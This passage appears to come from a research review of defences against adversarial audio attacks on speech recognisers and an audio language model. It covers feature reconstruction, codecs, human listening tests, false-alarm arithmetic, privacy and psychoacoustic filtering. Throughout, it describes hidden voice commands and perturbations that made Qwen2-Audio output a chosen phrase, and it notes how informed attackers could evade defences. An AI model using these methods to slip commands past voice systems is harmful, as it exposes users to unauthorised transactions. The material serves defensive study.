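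The other apparent contradiction is that mel reconstruction survived an informed attacker in *WaveGuard* at a limit of 500, while the vocoder failed at 328 and below. The attackers' different goals explain part of this. Joshi and colleagues' attacker had to produce any one of 39 wrong names, while the attacker in *WaveGuard* had to produce a particular sentence twice, with the right characters at every moment of the recording. The vocoder may also be easier to attack because it computes its output in one pass through a network, and training such networks relies on tracing how each input affects the output. Nobody has run both reconstructions on the same task against the same attacker, so it isn't clear how much each factor contributes.

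Wu and colleagues left informed attackers to future work. Their detector should be somewhat harder to beat than Joshi and colleagues' repair, because the attacker has to control the scores before and after the vocoder and make them agree. But an attacker who can control the vocoder's output that precisely could probably do both, at least with a slightly louder perturbation.

### Whisper, newer attacks and codecs

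Most of these experiments used systems from before 2021. In 2026, Liao and colleagues tested WaveGuard and AudioPure on Whisper-small. AudioPure, a method from 2023, adds a little noise to a recording and then uses a diffusion model to remove it, ideally along with the perturbation. They used both as repair methods and counted the remaining word errors, without testing whether the transcripts from before and after processing differed. They don't specify which of WaveGuard's five transformations they used, so they may not have tested phase reconstruction at all. The figures are for English read speech.

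| Recording | No defence | WaveGuard | AudioPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.75% | 6.76% | 6.17% |
| Standard attack (PGD) | 61.06% | 15.47% | 8.38% |
| Attack designed to transfer between models (VMI-FGSM) | 78.84% | 55.36% | 42.38% |
| Short sound placed before the speech | 99.52% | 7.62% | 6.80% |
| Altered speech generated by a vocoder | 75.43% | 57.03% | 70.86% |

WaveGuard repaired most of the damage from the standard attack and almost all of it from the short sound. It did little against the vocoder's altered speech, in which the perturbation is part of the generated voice. Liao and colleagues present this as a weakness of defences built for added noise. However, the attack designed to transfer was nearly as resistant to WaveGuard in their results, which weakens their case a little. That attack also made the speech sound much less natural, scoring 2.53 on an automatic five-point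 scale, compared with 3.59 for the vocoder's speech and 3.76 for the clean speech.

On Mandarin recordings, WaveGuard was even less effective against the vocoder-made speech, lowering the share of wrong characters only from 72.25% to 70.34%. AudioPure also did badly against this speech, but its Mandarin results are hard to interpret because it left more characters wrong in clean recordings (27.67%) than in recordings attacked with the short sound (5.96%).

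Ten volunteers who transcribed the vocoder-made English speech got only 5.47% of the words wrong, so people could still understand the sentences. WaveGuard probably had little effect because a vocoder produces the attack audio, so most of what a second reconstruction tends to remove is already gone. The attacker achieved this without knowing anything about WaveGuard. Comparing transcripts might still reveal the attack, because two garbled transcripts may be garbled in different ways, but Liao and colleagues did not test this.

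Neural codecs can also rebuild a recording, losing any detail that their short code doesn't hold. In the experiments with the Mask Diffusion Detector, three codecs made poor defences for speaker verification. They detected 45.4% to 65.8% of attacks at a threshold that flagged 5% of clean recordings. They also raised the error rate on clean speech from 1.4% to between 33.0% and 51.4%, which means they removed much of the speaker's identity along with the attack. According to *MDD*, earlier work had reported strong results with codecs trained on much more data, and the codecs performed worse when they were retrained on the same 100 hours of speech as the detector.

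A codec did far better in a test on an audio language model. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) attacked Qwen2-Audio with a four-second noise that made the model output "Hey Qwen". They then passed the noise through EnCodec, a neural codec, at several data rates, and ran the model ten times on each version.

| EnCodec data rate | Success of the original file | Success after loudspeaker and phone recording |
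|---|---|---|
| Not used | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 to 12 kilobits per second | 0% | 0% |
| 24 kilobits per second | 50% | 0% |

The attack partly survived only when the codec kept the most information, which suggests that the codec stopped it by removing detail. The re-recorded noise was fragile anyway, since changing its sampling rate by 20% stopped it. The original file still worked after that change, and it succeeded in 70% of runs even after a conventional noise-reduction program was used at its strongest setting, so the codec was clearly the better defence.

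This attack is the closest in this section to a hidden voice command, because a bystander hears noise while the machine receives an instruction. But the researchers computed the noise from scratch to produce the phrase, so it contains no speech for a person to discover in the codec's output. The test covered a single phrase and didn't measure what the codec does to ordinary requests. Sadasivan and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows about the codec could design the noise to survive it. Shifts in time had similarly stopped their attack until they took them into account.

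## What does a defender gain by inspecting the reconstructed signal?

Reconstruction gives the defender an approximation of the recogniser's input that a person can listen to. This adds less if the defender has also kept the recording or the filtered audio, which contain more information and need no estimated phase.

### Three signals to compare

| Signal | What it contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
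| Sound received | everything the microphone picked up | nothing the attacker played within the microphone's range |
| Sound after filtering | frequencies below the cut-off, with their phase | high tones and other high frequencies |
| Sound rebuilt from the model's input | an estimate that fits the stored features | the original phase and, with mel features, fine detail |

The first two signals differ only if the device samples fast enough. A circuit that filters out frequencies above 8,000 Hz and takes 16,000 samples a second never stores those frequencies. If a device takes 48,000 samples a second and software lowers the rate afterwards, the defender can keep both versions.

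If an attacker covers a command with tones above the cut-off, the filtered sound is enough to reveal the command. A listener who plays the received sound hears a loud whistle, then hears "pay money" in the filtered version.

The reconstructed signal is more useful when a later step discards something that confuses people. An ordinary front end discards little that does, apart from moderate phase changes, and listeners can mostly understand speech despite those. But some systems also suppress noise in the spectrogram. If that step removed the attacker's noise, the model would receive a fairly clean command while the filtered audio still sounded noisy. A defender would have to rebuild the sound from the cleaned spectrogram to hear what the model received.

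### When the server receives only features

The case for reconstruction is strongest when the server never receives the audio. Travers and colleagues point out that a phone or other client may compute the features and send them to a server that runs the model. An attacker can then write a malicious client, or intercept the connection and change the features. There may never have been a physical sound, and the defender can listen only to a reconstruction.

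Engineers designed a system of this kind more than twenty years ago. *The ETSI Extended Distributed Speech Recognition (DSR) Standards* (Ramabadran, Sorin and colleagues, 2003) describes European standards under which a phone sends cepstral coefficients to a server, which can turn them back into speech. One listed use is storing the features of banking or brokerage transactions to let a person verify them later or to meet legal requirements.

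In their method, the phone sends 13 coefficients, the frame's energy, the pitch and a label for how strongly the vocal folds are vibrating every 10 milliseconds. The pitch and label take an extra 800 bits a second. For a fully voiced frame, the server adds up sine waves at multiples of the pitch. It calculates their phases from the pitch, a typical vocal-fold pulse and the shape of the spectrum, rather than searching for them as Griffin-Lim does. Frames without voicing get random phases.

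Five professional transcribers tested the result on 5,827 words of newspaper passages, some with background noise. They got 0.55% of the words wrong in the original recordings, and 0.79% and 1.00% in the recordings rebuilt under the two standards. People can therefore understand speech rebuilt from very few numbers, at least if the client also sends the pitch. But the transcribers heard ordinary speech, and a pitch detector may fail on a command that sounds like noise.

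Mel features preserve ordinary speech well even without separate pitch data. In *From Sound to Occupancy*, Chae and Son (2026) rebuilt 200 spoken passages from 64 log-mel bands, using a small neural network and 60 rounds of Griffin-Lim. Whisper recovered 94.3% of the words from the rebuilt audio and 94.5% from the original. Their measure does not count words that Whisper wrongly inserts.

### A record of what the model was given

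A defender can also use stored features to establish what the model received. Suppose a bank's recogniser transcribed "transfer the money", and the customer denies saying it. The bank can feed the stored features to the same version of the model and check whether it produces the same transcript. A person can then listen to a reconstruction to judge whether those words are plausible.

A bank that has kept the audio can usually recompute the features if it also knows the exact front-end settings. Storing both the audio and the features guards against tampering between the microphone and the model. If the stored features don't match those computed from the recording, somebody changed the features or the recording, or the software differed. The bank can make this comparison without reconstructing the signal. Reconstruction only helps a person hear what the change did.

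Saving space is a weak reason to store a spectrogram instead of audio. At two bytes per number, 80 mel bands take 16,000 bytes a second, half as much as uncompressed 16-bit audio at 16,000 samples a second. An ordinary speech codec can make the audio much smaller than the spectrogram.

The features are also better evidence than the rebuilt sound, which is one of many sounds that fit them. An investigator who plays a reconstruction to a customer should say that it is an estimate, especially if a neural vocoder produced it.

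### Listening after a suspicious event

Travers and colleagues expect trained staff to investigate a login or transaction when, for example, a customer reports suspicious activity. The defender then has one recording to examine and some reason to distrust it.

A defender would learn most by asking one person who doesn't know the transcript to write down the words in the reconstructed sound, and another to do the same with the original recording. If the first person writes "pay money" and the second hears only noise, that is strong evidence of a disguised command. If neither understands anything, the attacker's disguise may have survived, the reconstruction may have damaged the words, or the recogniser may have made a mistake. The listeners also can't tell who played the sound.

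The listening study by Travers and colleagues gives some idea of how well lightly trained people notice suspicious audio. The researchers paid online workers $2.50 each for a task that took 25 minutes on average. Each worker first heard two genuine clips and four attacks, with the expected answers, then rated 30 more clips as normal, abnormal or unsure. Three of the 30 were pure tones, and the researchers rejected anyone who called one of them normal, admitted answering at random or couldn't hear the clips properly. They accepted 119 of the 150 submissions.

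| Clips | Rated abnormal |
|---|---|
| Speech with an inserted sine wave | 94.4% |
| Devil's Whisper, a command hidden in a song | 93.7% |
| Genuine speech, noisy | 46.22% |
| Genuine speech, chosen at random | 30.04% |

The workers listened to the attack audio itself and judged whether it sounded normal. They weren't asked to listen to reconstructions or identify words, so their results support listening to the original recording but don't show that anyone would understand a command in a reconstruction.

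The songs were easy to reject because the workers were judging recordings for a voice-login system, where nobody expects music. In a living room, a song from a loudspeaker is normal. The same workers did much worse on perturbations a hundred times smaller than the largest in the study, rating two kinds of attack at that strength normal almost as often as clean genuine speech.

Such listeners often call genuine speech abnormal, which limits how a defender can use them. If they checked a million ordinary recordings and called 30.04% of them abnormal, they would raise about 300,000 false alarms. The recordings they flag are much more likely to be attacks if they only check recordings after a complaint. Suppose that 50 of 100 disputed recordings are attacks like Devil's Whisper. The listeners would flag about 47 of the attacks and 15 of the 50 genuine recordings, so about three quarters of the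 flagged recordings would be attacks. With noisy genuine recordings, this share would fall to two thirds. The study had only two noisy genuine clips, so the exact figures could easily change with other recordings.

### Comparing outputs automatically

To check every command, a defender needs a program that compares the model's output before and after reconstruction. A large difference suggests an adversarial perturbation, but it doesn't show which output is right or what a person would hear. A hidden command may also cause no difference.

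Even a detector with few false alarms mostly flags innocent people if attacks are rare. Suppose that a voice-login system handles 1,000,000 attempts, 10 of which are attacks. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that are attacks, $d$ the share of attacks detected and $f$ the share of genuine attempts flagged. The share of alarms that are real is then

$$\frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)f}.$$

Wu and colleagues report detection rates for speaker verification at several false-alarm rates. The table applies their results for attack strength 10 to this hypothetical system.

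| Reconstruction | False-alarm rate | Attacks detected | Attacks caught, of 10 | Genuine users flagged | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griffin-Lim, from mel bands | 0.5% | 70.47% | 7 | 5,000 | 1 in 710 |
| Neural vocoder | 0.5% | 93.25% | 9 | 5,000 | 1 in 540 |
| Griffin-Lim, from mel bands | 0.1% | 59.66% | 6 | 1,000 | 1 in 170 |
| Neural vocoder | 0.1% | 88.60% | 9 | 1,000 | 1 in 110 |

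The better reconstruction catches two or three more attacks, but the false-alarm rate determines how much work the alarms cause. For half of the alarms to be real, a detector that catches 70% of attacks could flag only about 7 genuine users in a million. Wu and colleagues' test of 37,720 pairs of recordings is too small to measure a rate that low. The attackers in that test also didn't know about the detector, so a defender might catch fewer attacks in practice.

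Whether 5,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on how the system handles flagged commands. Asking one user in 200 for a PIN is a small nuisance. Having an employee spend three minutes on each flagged recording would take 250 hours and find seven attacks. Refusing the commands would be worse, and Abdullah and colleagues warn that users may switch to another product if a detector wrongly blocks legitimate commands.

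Having employees listen to the flagged recordings wouldn't easily eliminate the false alarms. If they judged the 5,000 flagged genuine recordings as the online workers judged random genuine speech, they would still call about 1,500 of them abnormal. The program should therefore combine the comparison with other evidence, such as an unusual payment or a new device.

### What the extra processing costs

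In 2021, Hussain and colleagues timed their detector on an Intel Xeon processor. Mel reconstruction took an average of 0.569 seconds per clip, while transcription took 2.540 seconds with DeepSpeech and 4.212 seconds with Google's Lingvo. If the original and reconstructed audio are transcribed in parallel, the user's wait increases only by the reconstruction time, which is 22% of DeepSpeech's transcription time. Total computation still more than doubles, because the recogniser runs twice in addition to the reconstruction.

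Both steps are now much faster on suitable hardware. *Flow2GAN* (2025) reports speeds for several vocoders on an NVIDIA H20 graphics processor and an Intel Xeon processor, and *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) reports speeds for recognisers. The table converts some of their figures into the time needed to process a million five-second commands.

| Program | Speed, times real time | Time for a million commands |
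|---|---|---|
| Vocos vocoder, graphics processor | 6,441 | 13 minutes |
| Vocos vocoder, ordinary processor | 388 | 3.6 hours |
| BigVGAN vocoder, graphics processor | 70 | 20 hours |
| Granite Speech 4.0 1B recogniser | 280 | 5 hours |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B recogniser | 148 | 9.4 hours |

These measurements come from different set-ups, so only large differences between them are meaningful. The second transcription takes longer than the reconstruction when the vocoder is fast, but the reconstruction can take longer with a large vocoder such as BigVGAN, which needed more than 23 seconds on the ordinary processor for five seconds of sound.

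These figures depend on processing many recordings together, so a live system may also be slower. *NLE* (2026) describes a recogniser built on a language model that ran at 430 times real time on batches of 96 recordings but at 12 times real time on one recording. At the slower speed, a second transcript of a five-second command takes about 0.4 seconds.

On a phone or smart speaker, the software matters as much as the vocoder. According to *Comparative Analysis of Fast and High-Fidelity Neural Vocoders for Low-Latency Streaming Synthesis* (2025), HiFi-GAN needs 28 billion multiplications and additions per second of audio, and Vocos needs only 1.3 billion. But converting Vocos to ONNX, a common format for running models on different devices, raises its count to 47 billion, because slower operations replace its Fourier transforms. MS-Wavehax, a smaller vocoder, needs 2.3 billion in the same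 format.

### Looking for missing energy

A defender can also compare the energy of the received and rebuilt sounds. If an attacker adds a 12,000 Hz tone with 100 times the power of the speech, about 99% of the received energy is missing from the reconstruction. Most of what people heard therefore never reached the model, which is a good reason to look more closely.

Energy above 8,000 Hz in the reconstructed signal doesn't prove an attack, because jangling keys, hiss and the consonant "s" also produce it. Checking for this energy also tends to miss block reversal, which moves so little energy above the cut-off that ordinary reconstruction errors can be just as large.

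The defender can do this check without reconstruction. An accurate reconstruction has nearly the same energy in each band as the filtered sound, so the missing energy is what the filter removed, and a program can measure that directly in the recording.

The recording is also better for finding traces of a loudspeaker. Abdullah and colleagues suggest checking the energy between 20 and 60 Hz, but a spectrogram with 40 Hz spacing has only one bin centre in that range, at 40 Hz. A mel front end may merge that bin with its neighbours or leave it out. A defender who deletes the audio and keeps only the features could lose the best evidence that the command came from a loudspeaker.

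### Privacy

Features detailed enough to expose a hidden command can also expose private conversations. Chae and Son studied what someone could learn by stealing data from microphones that detect whether an office is occupied. The ordinary log-mel frames revealed nearly all the words, as described above. A network trained on labelled recordings of 40 speakers also identified the speaker from these frames in 98.2% of cases, compared with 2.5% by chance. A company should therefore protect stored spectrograms as carefully as recordings.

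When the data was reduced to one set of averages and variations per second, the attacker recovered only 0.8% of the words but still identified the speaker in 97.8% of the passages. A trained network that sent eight numbers a second lowered speaker identification to 46.6% and word recovery to 0.1%. Chae and Son caution that a stronger attacker might recover more.

A hospital sensor shows the same trade-off. *Machine listening in a neonatal intensive care unit* (2024) describes a device that stores sound levels in third-octave bands. In a listening test with 12 people, the pseudo-inverse and Griffin-Lim failed to recover intelligible speech from this record. That protects families and staff if the memory card is stolen, but it would make the record useless for exposing a hidden command. The test covered only these classical methods, so a neural vocoder might recover more.

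A better reconstruction algorithm would help a thief as well as an investigator, so a defender can't avoid this conflict by choosing one. The defender would reduce the risk by keeping only commands that triggered a sensitive action and deleting them once the period for complaints has passed.

### Making the attacker use audible sound

Researchers in Bochum, Germany, tried to limit the machine to what a person can hear, which is almost the opposite of letting a person hear what the machine receives. In 2019, Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *How voice assistants follow inaudible commands* described an early version that passed audio through an MP3 encoder before it reached the recogniser. MP3 compression removes sounds that people can't hear, and the hidden messages stopped working unless the attackers moved them into the audible range.

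Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, built this idea into the Kaldi recogniser. Their program estimates how loud each frequency must be for people to hear it. This threshold rises near other loud sounds, which can mask quieter ones. If $L(h,k)$ is the level of an STFT entry and $H(h,k)$ is the hearing threshold, both in decibels, the program sets the entry to zero when

$$L(h,k)\le H(h,k)+\Phi.$$

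Raising the margin $\Phi$ also removes faint but audible sounds. The program then discards frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz. Filtering the speech raised an unmodified Kaldi's word error rate from 5.90% to 8.74%, so the researchers retrained the recogniser on filtered speech. The retrained system had a word error rate of 6.10% with $\Phi=0$.

In the test, an attacker who knew the whole system tried to turn 50 recordings into "send secret financial report". The table uses the least noisy successful version of each recording. A negative last figure means the perturbation was stronger than the speech.

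| System | Successful attacks | Speech level above perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Kaldi, attack hidden below hearing thresholds | 37 of 50 | 8.71 dB |
| $\Phi=0$ | 50 of 50 | 3.36 dB |
| $\Phi=6$ | 46 of 50 | −4.71 dB |
| $\Phi=9$ | 27 of 50 | −7.14 dB |
| $\Phi=12$ | 2 of 50 | −15.62 dB |
| $\Phi=14$ | 0 of 50 | – |

Eisenhofer and colleagues highlight an average increase of 24.33 decibels in the perturbation, the difference between the first row and the row for $\Phi=12$. That average includes only two successful attacks on the protected system, so the fall in the success rate is stronger evidence. The protection also makes the recogniser less accurate, and at $\Phi=14$ it got 7.83% of ordinary words wrong.

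The mildest setting did little against attacks hidden in music. With $\Phi=0$, all 50 succeeded, and their perturbations were on average 26.35 decibels below the music. For the attack without psychoacoustic hiding against unmodified Kaldi, the corresponding figure was 23.26 decibels. At $\Phi=12$, only three succeeded, and their perturbations were almost as strong as the music.

Eisenhofer and colleagues also asked 355 online participants to rate the sound quality of attacked and original recordings. The participants could clearly hear the difference when the attack targeted the protected system. Like Travers and colleagues' workers, they judged how the audio sounded and didn't try to find a hidden message. The researchers say the ultimate goal is an attack whose words people can understand, which they leave to future work.

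Their filter has an important practical advantage over reconstruction because it adds little computing and protects every command without a second transcript or an investigator. But it requires retraining, and somebody must still notice the noise. It would probably do little against hidden voice commands made by block reversal, which are already audible.
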